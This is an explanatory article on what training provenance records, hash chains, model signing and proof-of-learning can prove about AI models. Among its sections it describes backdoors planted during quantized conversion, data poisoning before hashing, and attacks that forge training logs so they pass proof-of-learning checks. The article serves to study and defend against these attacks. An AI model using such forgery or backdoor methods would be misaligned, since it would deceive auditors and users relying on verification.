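# What provenance records can and cannot prove about AI systems

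## Provenance records and the five claims made from them

In machine learning, a provenance record lists the data, code, settings and steps that, by the developer's account, produced a model. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) distinguishes between data provenance and model provenance. Data provenance is the history of a dataset from its origin through every later transformation, while model provenance covers a model's architecture, successive versions, parameters, settings, code and libraries. People draw five separate claims from such a record: that nobody has tampered with it, that the training happened as described, that the code was right, that the model is good, and that somebody will answer for the model. Evidence for one of these claims can leave the other four unproven.

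### How training produces a model

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good values of those weights. It usually starts from random values and repeats one small operation many times. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes that operation as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the program runs a batch, a small set of training examples, through the model and compares the predictions with the right answers. The loss measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, the program calculates a slope for each weight, which is how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. The program then takes a gradient step, moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A multiplier called the learning rate controls the size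 of the move. With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.40.

Most training programs do something slightly more elaborate. The optimizer, the part of the program that applies the step, also keeps running totals of earlier gradients. One common version, momentum, multiplies the old total by 0.9, adds the new slope, and moves the weight by the learning rate times the result. If the old total was 0, the weight in the example still goes to 0.40. If it was 2, the new total is 2.8 and the weight goes to 0.22. The weight and the batch were identical in both cases, and the outcomes differ because the totals differed. These totals are the optimizer state, and nobody can reproduce a step without them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accordingly write a training step as a function with three inputs and two outputs:

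$$f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) = (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state and d for the batch. A training run applies f repeatedly, with each output used as the next input. The training program is the declared code and settings that make up f.

A checkpoint is a copy of a training run saved at one point. Using a finished model requires only its weights, but resuming its training also requires the optimizer state. According to *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, such a checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model alone. At four bytes per weight, a model with a billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, so each full checkpoint would take up 8 to 12 gigabytes.

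Chance also enters the run, mainly through the initial weights and the order of the data. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting value, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence again. Recording the seed therefore helps make the run repeatable, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) warns that results may differ between releases and platforms even with identical seeds. One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel do not always add them in the same order, and the tiny differences can grow over a long run.

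Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that the same procedure, run honestly twice from different random starting weights, produces two different and equally valid models. But a few training steps can be repeated almost perfectly, apart from rounding, given the starting checkpoint and the exact batches.

### What a training record holds

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, give a fairly complete list of the contents:

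- the datasets, with their versions and the rule for sampling from them
- the training scripts and configuration, down to the exact saved version of the code
- the software environment, including the versions of critical libraries
- the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the random seeds
- the type of chip and its driver software
- start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and fingerprints of the output files

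The list includes much more than the data because even exact knowledge of a model's training data does not settle how the model will behave. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the training procedure and the computing environment also shape its behaviour.

Published records vary widely in detail. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release with checkpoints from every major stage of training, from the first pass over bulk text to the final reinforcement learning, together with the configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols. *OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further and includes the full pretraining dataset, every intermediate checkpoint and tools for replaying any single step. It argues that the weights, data and recipe in an ordinary open release do not let a user confirm that the recipe produced the weights. Because of the rounding problem,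 an honest attempt to repeat the training may not produce matching weights, so a mismatch could also hide undisclosed data or a deliberately planted behaviour.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle roots

Terabytes of checkpoints are awkward to publish, and a developer may not want to publish them at all. Four cryptographic tools let the developer commit to the exact contents of these files using very short values.

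A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest edit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3. A 12-gigabyte checkpoint also produces 64 characters. Anyone who has a file's hash can later recompute it from the file and check whether the two match.

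A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual security goal, which is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot feasibly sign a new one. For example, if a laboratory signs the hash of its released weights, a user who downloads them from another site can check that they are the laboratory's weights, but the signature does not show how the laboratory made them.

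A commitment lets the owner of a piece of information fix it now and reveal it later. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, so that the owner cannot later open it to different content. If a developer published a commitment to its list of training files in March and opened it for a regulator in September, the regulator would know that the list was the one committed to in March. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding. If the content is only "yes" or "no", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. Practical schemes therefore hash the content together with a long random number, which the owner reveals when opening the commitment.

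A Merkle root is a single hash that commits to many items at once. For four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the values for A and B together and the values for C and D together, and finally hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that C was among the four, the developer provides C, the hash of D, and the combined hash for A and B. The checker rebuilds the root from these and compares it with the original, without seeing A, B or D. Each doubling of the number of items adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for about a million checkpoints needs only 20 hashes. In SciCheck, the trainer publishes one root per epoch (one full pass through the training data).

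### The five claims

An agronomist tests a fertiliser on twenty plots, treating the ten on the sunny side of the field and leaving the ten shaded ones untreated. She measures every harvest carefully and records the figures in ink the same day, and a notary seals the notebook. Ten years later the seal is intact and every figure is true. The experiment still cannot show whether the fertiliser works, because the sun alone could explain the bigger harvest. The fertiliser may be excellent, but the notebook cannot prove it. The notebook also cannot establish who pays if a farmer relies on her advice and loses a crop.

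The same separations hold for a training run.

**Integrity** means that nobody has changed the record since its keeper fixed it. The evidence is a hash, commitment or signature from that date, preferably with a copy held by someone the keeper does not control. Integrity does not show that the record was true when it was written. If the agronomist had invented her harvest figures before the notary arrived, the seal would have protected the invented figures equally well. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, by the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, uses the word more broadly, to include the quality of the data that enter a system and the correctness of the processing. Those properties are important, but the narrow sense is more useful here because it is limited to what a hash can establish by itself.

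**Faithful computation** means that the declared program ran on the declared inputs and gave the stated output. In the notation above, every recorded pair of weights and optimizer state must equal f applied to the preceding pair and batch. A checker can get evidence of this by re-execution, which means repeating part of the computation and comparing the result with the record. Evidence can also come from a mathematical proof that the computation took place, or from a signed statement by the hardware about which code it loaded and ran. A tamper-evident log is not enough. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger and states that checking it establishes the integrity and traceability of the recorded evidence, but not whether the machine executed the training correctly.

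Any check of this kind can go wrong in two directions. It is complete if it accepts honest records and sound if it rejects false ones, and both usually hold only up to some small probability of error. Nguyen and colleagues define them for their statistical setting as

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{honest run}] \ge 1 - \text{FalsePositive}$$

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{dishonest run}] \le \text{FalseNegative}$$

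where FalsePositive is the chance that the check rejects an honest run and FalseNegative the chance that it accepts a cheating one. The two pull against each other, since a stricter check catches more cheats and also throws out more honest work.

A check can confirm that a run used its declared inputs even if those inputs are mislabelled. For example, a file called "licensed news articles" might contain articles that carry no licence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. It treats provenance and proofs as complementary, with provenance covering which datasets were eligible and proofs covering which batches and updates the trainer actually used.

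**Code correctness** means that the program does what its programmers intended or its specification requires. Evidence comes from reading the code, testing it on cases with known answers, comparing it with the specification and, for some small programs, proving mathematically that it meets the specification. The agronomist's code was incorrect in this sense because it did not compare what she meant it to compare. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in the Martian atmosphere in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software gave thrust data in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds. Re-running either program on the same inputs would still have confirmed its output. Similarly, a computer can execute a training step exactly as written even if the step contains a mistake.

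**Result quality** means that the finished model behaves well enough, and safely enough, for its use. The evidence comes from testing the model on tasks like the intended ones, trying to provoke harmful output, and observing its behaviour after release. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes verification, which checks a system against a specific requirement or claim, from assessment, which evaluates its performance, capabilities and effects on society. A model with no records may be excellent, and good code, good intentions and intact files do not guarantee a good model. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when some rare trigger is in the input.

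**Accountability** means that an identified party must explain the result to someone entitled to ask, and bears consequences if the explanation is bad. A record can help trace a decision to a person, but the obligation comes from outside the record, so the evidence for accountability is a law, a contract, a named office or a working appeals procedure. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They use "auditability" for technologies that let third parties and regulators supervise, challenge or monitor a model, while accountability in the policy documents they survey concerns matters such as legal responsibility and the ability to appeal.

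### Who wants provenance records

Scientists want provenance records because repeating a large training run costs too much. Nguyen and colleagues cite two examples from fields where repetition is rare. A 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease drew resources for nearly two decades before most of its authors moved to retract it over manipulated images, and a well-known replication effort in psychology reproduced only 36 of 100 studies. Liu and Sharma think machine learning is heading the same way, because a single conference received some 60,000 submissions in one year and readers must retrain a model to check a claim about it. They would move the burden of proof to the trainer, who is already paying for the run and can produce evidence during it.

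Buyers want to know whether they got what they paid for. A company that hires another firm to train a model wants to know that the firm used the agreed data and settings. Someone who pays for a model over the internet cannot see which model produces the answers, and Balan and colleagues observe that the seller could substitute one that is cheaper to run. For organisations that download free weights, the risk is that an attacker may have altered the files or forged the account of their origin. Tan and colleagues want these organisations to check signed claims before they admit a model to their own systems, and to quarantine it when the evidence is weak.

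Regulators often have difficulty linking a document to the model it is supposed to describe. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, an inspector examines a dataset and finds no harmful or copyrighted material, but this guarantees nothing about the model, because the developer may have trained it on a different dataset. The European Union's AI Act demands more transparency and auditability, while companies want to keep their data and weights secret. This conflict explains much of the interest in commitments and in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

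The problem is hardest for negotiators of international agreements, because the parties may be rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. A state would need to confirm that its rival's declared models were developed as claimed. It would also need to know that the rival has no undeclared training runs or hidden data centres, which even a perfect record of one run cannot show. Baker and colleagues also caution that proving a model was trained with fewer than the permitted number of operations would not establish whether that limit makes anyone safer.

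## Hash-chained logs and signed models: proving that a record was not changed

A regulator or buyer who receives a training record first needs to know whether it has changed since the developer first wrote it, because the file has usually sat on the developer's own machines for months. Two deployed systems address versions of this problem. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) signs the files of released models. Both draw on an older and simpler device, the hash chain.

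### A three-entry training log

In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash computed from the entry's own content and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here r is the content of an entry, H is the hash function, and the double bar joins the two values end to end. Each hash is an input to the next, so the last one depends on every entry in the log.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new record, and keeps the last three digits. A developer logs the loss every thousand steps, leaving out the decimal point, and starts the chain at 500. The first loss is 2.91, so the calculation is 37 × 500 + 291 = 18,791, and the first hash is 791. The second loss spikes to 3.47, and the developer later changes it to 2.47 to avoid explaining the spike.

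| Entry | Loss as logged | Original hash | Loss after the edit | Hash the edited log should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 791 | 2.91 | 791 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 614 | 2.47 | 514 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 938 | 2.20 | 238 |

If the developer edits only the loss, a checker who recomputes the chain gets 514 at entry 2, finds 614 in the file, and rejects the log. If the developer then corrects that hash, the check fails at entry 3, where the checker gets 238 and finds 938. The developer can correct that one too, leaving a file that holds 791, 514 and 238, with every link correct and the spike gone. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), which proposes such a log for exchanges between AI agents, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage can rewrite the log from the altered entry onwards and recompute every later hash.

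Such a change can be detected with an anchor, a copy of the latest hash held by someone the developer does not control. Suppose the developer sent 938 to a scientific journal on the day of the third entry. The journal can compare it with 238 and see that the history has changed, even if it never saw the original log. To identify which entry changed, it would need anchors from earlier points. If the developer sends an anchor every evening, it can still rewrite that day's entries undetected until then.

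With the toy function, the developer could bring the last hash back to 938 by also changing the third loss to 9.20, since 37 × 514 + 920 = 19,938. A real hash function must not allow this, and with SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, traces linked hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed them in 1991 for time-stamping documents. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later designed a scheme to protect existing log entries when an attacker takes over the machine. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday finds only the current key, so they cannot forge Monday's entries, but they can write anything from then on.

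### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Checking a single entry in a hash chain can be slow. To confirm that the latest hash covers the first of a million entries, a reader must recompute the whole chain. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged log entries in a tree instead, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes its Merkle tree as essentially the same as theirs.

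The example log has seven entries, with hashes a to g. Here ab is the hash of a and b joined, abcd is the hash of ab and cd joined, and so on. The root combines abcd with efg. An inclusion proof works like the Merkle proof for a single checkpoint. The proof for the fourth entry consists of c, ab and efg, which the reader combines with d to rebuild the root.

For a log of about a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes, however large the entries are.

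A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root of a log with three entries, which was the hash of ab and c. The log now has seven entries, and its operator sends the hashes c, d, ab and efg. The reader combines ab with c and compares the result with the saved root. The reader then combines c with d, ab with cd, and abcd with efg, and compares the final result with the new root. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged, because the same ab and c went into both calculations. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum length of such a proof as the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for a million entries. The holder of an anchor can therefore follow a growing log for years while storing only one root at a time.

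### Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site's address. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities. In 2011 attackers broke into one of them, DigiNotar. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces Certificate Transparency to that break-in.

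*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes how Certificate Transparency works today. A certificate authority normally sends a draft of each certificate to a log before issuing it. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree, typically within 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamp in the finished certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require timestamps from two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. Anyone can download the logs, and a bank can pay a monitoring firm to look for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Rogue certificates from Symantec were discovered through these logs.

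An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the log lets the bank find it, with the authority's signature attached. The version by Laurie and colleagues is an experimental specification. It formally replaces version 1, but Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted it. Browsers still follow version 1.

### Signing model files

A released model is a folder of files, including the weights (often split into several pieces), the configuration, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into units. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file and every signature would still be valid.

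The publisher can sign a model with a company certificate, with a bare key, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how signing with Sigstore works. The publisher's computer generates a new key pair, and the publisher logs in with an account at a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate, typically valid for only 10 minutes, that links the public key to that account. The publisher signs the model's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns an inclusion proof. The publisher then no longer needs the secret key. To verify a downloaded model, a user hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the signed ones, and checks the signature, the account name and the inclusion proof.

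Hashing the files takes almost all of the time needed to sign a model. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 14-gigabyte Gemma-2b in 1.4 seconds. The 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B files took 32 minutes, of which signing and logging took about 0.6 seconds. These times are negligible compared with the time needed for training.

So far, a signed list contains little about how the model was made. Maruseac and colleagues mention training data sources and hardware only as planned additions. The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, so a model changed between the end of training and signing would still carry a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing as early as possible,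 and again at publication.

Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using a company certificate, and its instructions for checking a signature do not involve a public log. OpenSSF also reports a prototype integration with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Publishers on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, have long been able to sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. Those studies predate the OpenSSF format, so their results are better evidence of how little people like managing keys than of how widely the format will be adopted. Signing is also uncommon in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion saved changes to source code and found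 signatures on 17.6% of them. Only 0.02% of those signatures were of the type that includes Sigstore's.

People also often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To run a model on a personal computer, most users download a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up about 4 bits instead of 16. Usually a third party makes this copy, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The third party can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a third party who plants a backdoor during conversion can sign the result just as validly. To link the copy to the original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

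In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, the usual format for such copies. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion under their protocol, partly because the format has no field for the software environment in which the conversion ran. They then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. After they supplied two undisclosed settings, seven of eight test files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. One of the settings controls how the compiler rounds when it combines a multiplication with an addition. Fixing that setting produced identical files on every platform they tested and reduced quality by about 0.06% on a standard measure. The Debian project, which distributes a version of Linux, can already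 rebuild over 96% of its packages exactly, which suggests that the obstacle for models is more a matter of habit than a fundamental limit.

### What remains possible in an intact log

The developer in the toy example could have written 2.47 in the first place, and the anchor would then protect the false number. In Certificate Transparency, site owners can catch false entries because every certificate names a site, and the site's owner knows whether the certificate is genuine and has a strong reason to check. Often only the developer knows what the training loss was, so nobody else can check a training log in this way. Hashed datasets have the same limit. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed signed hashes for the data, software and finished model, so that nobody could substitute altered versions unnoticed.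 But if an attacker poisons the data before its creator computes the hash, the poisoned version will pass the check.

One remedy is for an outsider to repeat some of the logged training steps, which takes computing time and requires access to checkpoints and data. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a method that takes almost no resources to run, which it calls the claimant model. Readers decide which signers they trust, accept signed claims from them, and trust a signer less after catching a false claim. However, somebody still has to catch the false claim, and the signature does not help them do so.

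An event may also never be logged. If a developer trains ten models and logs only the best, the log is intact but omits the other nine runs. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a commitment to the training data that would let a developer prove that a particular novel was not in it, without revealing the rest of the data. The proof covers only the data on the committed list, so it would still succeed if the developer trained on the novel but left it off the list.

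In Certificate Transparency, the log's operator can carry out the corresponding attack by signing a timestamp for a rogue certificate and never adding the certificate to the log. Monitors cannot find the certificate because they look only at the log. The timestamp together with a failed inclusion proof would expose the operator, but no major browser asks for inclusion proofs, partly because the request would reveal which sites the user visits. Instead, Google collects timestamps from Chrome users who opt in and checks them against the logs, which means those users share information about their browsing with Google. Treitz used software that searches for attacks on a formal model of the protocol to show that, with this auditing, the system can identify the culprits even if the log's operator is dishonest. Without the auditing, Certificate Transparency can do so only if the operator is honest.

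This remedy works poorly for training. Browsers can require websites' certificates to be logged because a certificate is useless unless browsers accept it, but a training run can go ahead without anyone's acceptance. A company can refuse to install models without records, as Tan and colleagues recommend, but that affects only models from outside the company. For runs that stay inside a laboratory, the evidence has to come from outside the log, such as from an independent count of the hours the laboratory's chips were busy.

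Deleting entries from the end of a log is easier still. If the developer deletes the third entry of the toy log, the hashes 791 and 614 remain and both are correct. A developer could do this to hide that a run collapsed near the end. Only an anchor taken after the third entry exposes the deletion. Anchors should therefore include the number of entries, and the log should have a final entry that marks the end of the run. For runs still in progress, the developer can send an anchor at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing one is a warning. The recipient must then be reachable all the time, and an ordinary network failure will look suspicious.

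A log's operator can also keep two versions and show each to a different reader. In an example from *Fortress* (2026), this is hard to detect because the two readers, Alice and Bob, communicate through the server they want to check. The operator shows them different logs and intercepts any message in which they might compare them. Each can ask for consistency proofs and receive valid ones, because entries have only been added to each version. Laurie and colleagues admit the problem and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

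Sigstore's log alone does not guarantee that every user gets the same model. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore for models on the ground that it makes split-view attacks impossible, but if that claim rests on the log alone, it assumes that all users see the same log. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different users. Even with an honest operator, a publisher could sign two different models under one name and log both. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log but doesn't show whether there is a second one, so somebody has to search the log for duplicates.

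Readers can defend against split views by comparing roots over a channel that the operator does not control. Certificate Transparency recommends this practice, called gossip, but does not specify how to do it. Gossip misses some attacks. If the operator leaves a certificate out of the log for everyone, all readers have the same root, so comparing roots does not reveal the omission. Treitz found that the gossip proposal he studied does not remove the need for an honest log. *NovaFabric* adopts a stricter method, in which a group of independent witnesses must sign each new root before users accept it. An operator who wants to show two versions then needs the witnesses' help. But the method requires finding witnesses who are truly independent, keeping them online, and waiting for their signatures.

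Finally, a thief with the signing key can produce valid signatures for anything. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack as a warning about leaked keys, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Sigstore reduces this risk by using certificates that expire after 10 minutes, but a thief who takes over the publisher's login account can get a new certificate at any time. The forged signature would then appear in Rekor under the publisher's name. The publisher can find it by checking the log regularly, though small publishers may not do so. An anchor with a reliable date still distinguishes records signed before the theft from later forgeries.

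### What the standards leave out

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known standard for protecting ordinary software between its source code and its users. Version 1.2, current as of April 2026, added rules for protecting the source code itself. A rating such as Build Level 3 means that the producer followed certain security practices when it turned source code into a finished program. According to the SLSA documentation, a rating does not show whether the programmers followed secure coding practices, and it does not identify organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. Such an organisation could meet the requirements if its build system were well protected. Tan and colleagues add that SLSA and Sigstore largely neglect the history of the training data and the way a model changes over successive versions.

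The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a working group on a related framework called SCITT. As in Sigstore, signatures in SCITT are tied to identities and stored in a transparency log. In 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues chose not to use it for models because it was at an early stage of development and, by its own description, unsuitable for production. SCITT cannot stop a dishonest issuer from signing and registering a false statement, but it can make the statement hard to disown later because the issuer's identity is attached to it.

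The Coalition for Secure AI makes the same distinction for models in one passage of its paper. It separates claims that a file is unchanged from claims about how it was made and claims about its properties, such as a test score, and it states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Elsewhere in the paper, it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". The cryptography does not support this claim. A signature can show whether a hospital ran the file the producer released, which would clear the producer if somebody else had tampered with it. But if the model was already bad when the producer released it, the signature could help the hospital show that the fault was the producer's.

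## Proof-of-learning: checking a training log by repeating parts of it

Repeating parts of a logged training run can provide evidence that the run took place, which an intact log alone does not show. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) built a protocol on this idea for two situations. The owner of a stolen model could show a court that it had done the training and the thief had not, and a company that sends training work to other people's machines could confirm that those machines had done the work. Other researchers broke the protocol the same year.

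### How the protocol works

The trainer saves a checkpoint every k training steps and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the log so that only the checker can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. These steps stop a thief from copying the log and claiming to have had it first.

The checker first examines the initial weights. If the trainer claims a random start, the weights should look like draws from the declared distribution. Without this check, a thief could claim that a stolen model's weights were the random start and log a few more steps of training. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare a set of numbers with a distribution. It is sensitive enough that ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed it after an average of seven training steps.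 If the run started from an existing model, the trainer must provide that model's log too.

The checker then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each epoch. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the recorded batches, and accepts the result if

$$d(\theta'_{t+k}, \theta_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here θ stands for the logged weights, θ′ for the weights the checker gets, d for a measure of distance and δ for the tolerance. One common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. If the log lists a model's two weights as 0.40 and 0.70 and the checker gets 0.43 and 0.66, the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

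Jia and colleagues chose to check the steps with the largest weight changes because they expected a forger to join two genuine pieces of training, a short run from random weights and a little extra training of the stolen model. The log then has one very large jump where the pieces meet. In their test, repeating only the largest step in each epoch was enough to find it. The same number of steps chosen at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including the jump.

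The test run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and one check per epoch, the checker repeats 20,000 steps, about a quarter of the training. If a trainer saves only one checkpoint per epoch, as many do, the protocol's minimum of one check per epoch means repeating the whole run. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for checking but takes more storage.

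### Why the check needs a tolerance

Repeating a training step on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most training, rarely gives exactly the same weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trace the differences to auto-tuning, in which the software times several ways of doing a calculation just before running it and picks the fastest. The choice can differ between runs, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

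Jia and colleagues measured the error in repeated training as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from different random weights, so an error of 1 means that the repeated model is no closer to the original than an unrelated one. Repeating one step of ResNet-20 gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run, from the same initial weights and with the same batches, gave 0.955. Restricting PyTorch to deterministic operations reduced this to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For the larger ResNet-50, it did not reduce the error.

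The checker therefore has to repeat short stretches of training, starting each from a logged checkpoint so that errors cannot build up. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest repeat and smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

The central claim was about cost. Jia and colleagues required that forging a log should cost at least as much, on average, as the training:

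$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{train}}] \le \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{forge}}]$$

This was meant to hold for every method of forgery, including those that produce a false log that happens to pass the check, but the support for it was narrower. Jia and colleagues considered a forger who starts with the stolen weights and works backwards to a plausible beginning. Each backward step needs at least one gradient computation, so it takes at least as much computation as a step of training. They knew of no formal proof that this approach always takes as much computation as training, and they presented the claim as a conjecture. They tested other methods experimentally, but only those they could think of.

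The proof-of-learning paper did not claim that forgery was impossible. Someone who uses as much computation as the original trainer can produce a log that passes, and the protocol counts that as honest work. The protocol also cannot connect a model to an imitation trained on its answers. It does not test whether the trainer had a right to use the data or whether the finished model is any good.

### How forged logs passed

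Jia and colleagues had allowed for a forger who can alter the training data. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) made up a series of checkpoints, then altered the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until repeating the training steps gave results that matched the checkpoints within the tolerance.

Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations. Zhang and colleagues estimated that their forgery needed 31 per logged step, so it took less computation than honest training for any log shorter than about 2,516 steps. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, forged logs of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed and took less time to make than the real one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps. A faster version of the attack widened the ranges to 1,000 to 6,000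 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 to 4,000 on CIFAR-100.

Congyu Fang and all seven researchers who proposed the original protocol then examined the attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker choose the number of training steps between checkpoints, which the checker is supposed to set. The attack had used 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and it failed when Fang and colleagues reduced both by a factor of ten. But they agreed that the protocol was insecure, and they found forgeries that needed less computation and did not depend on such settings.

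They measured computation in forward passes, with an honest training step taking about three. Their most efficient forgery needs at most one forward pass per logged checkpoint, however many training steps are supposed to separate checkpoints. With 100 steps between checkpoints, honest training takes 300 forward passes per checkpoint, so the forgery takes about a three-hundredth as much computation. They also timed the code from Zhang and colleagues and found that one operation took far longer than the group had assumed. By the new count, the slower version of that attack would not have saved any computation on CIFAR-10, which conflicts with the original timings. The more efficient forgery leaves no such doubt that forging a log can take less computation than honest training.

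The protocol failed partly because the tolerance was a fixed number. Suppose a model has one weight and the tolerance is 0.01. In an honest log, the weight moves from 0.50 to 0.40, and the checker gets 0.401 when repeating the step. The error is 0.001, or 1% of the move. In a forged log, the weight moves from 0.500 to 0.495, but the checker's repeat leaves it at 0.500. The error is 0.005, so the step passes even though the repeat reproduced none of the move. Checking more steps does not help, since the forgery by Fang and colleagues passed even when the checker repeated every step in the log.

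The other weakness was the rule for selecting steps. A forger who knows that the checker will repeat the five largest updates in each epoch can make those five genuine and invent the rest. Jia and colleagues had noticed this risk and suggested adding some random checks. According to Fang and colleagues, nobody knows how to choose a small set of steps whose correctness would guarantee that all the others are correct.

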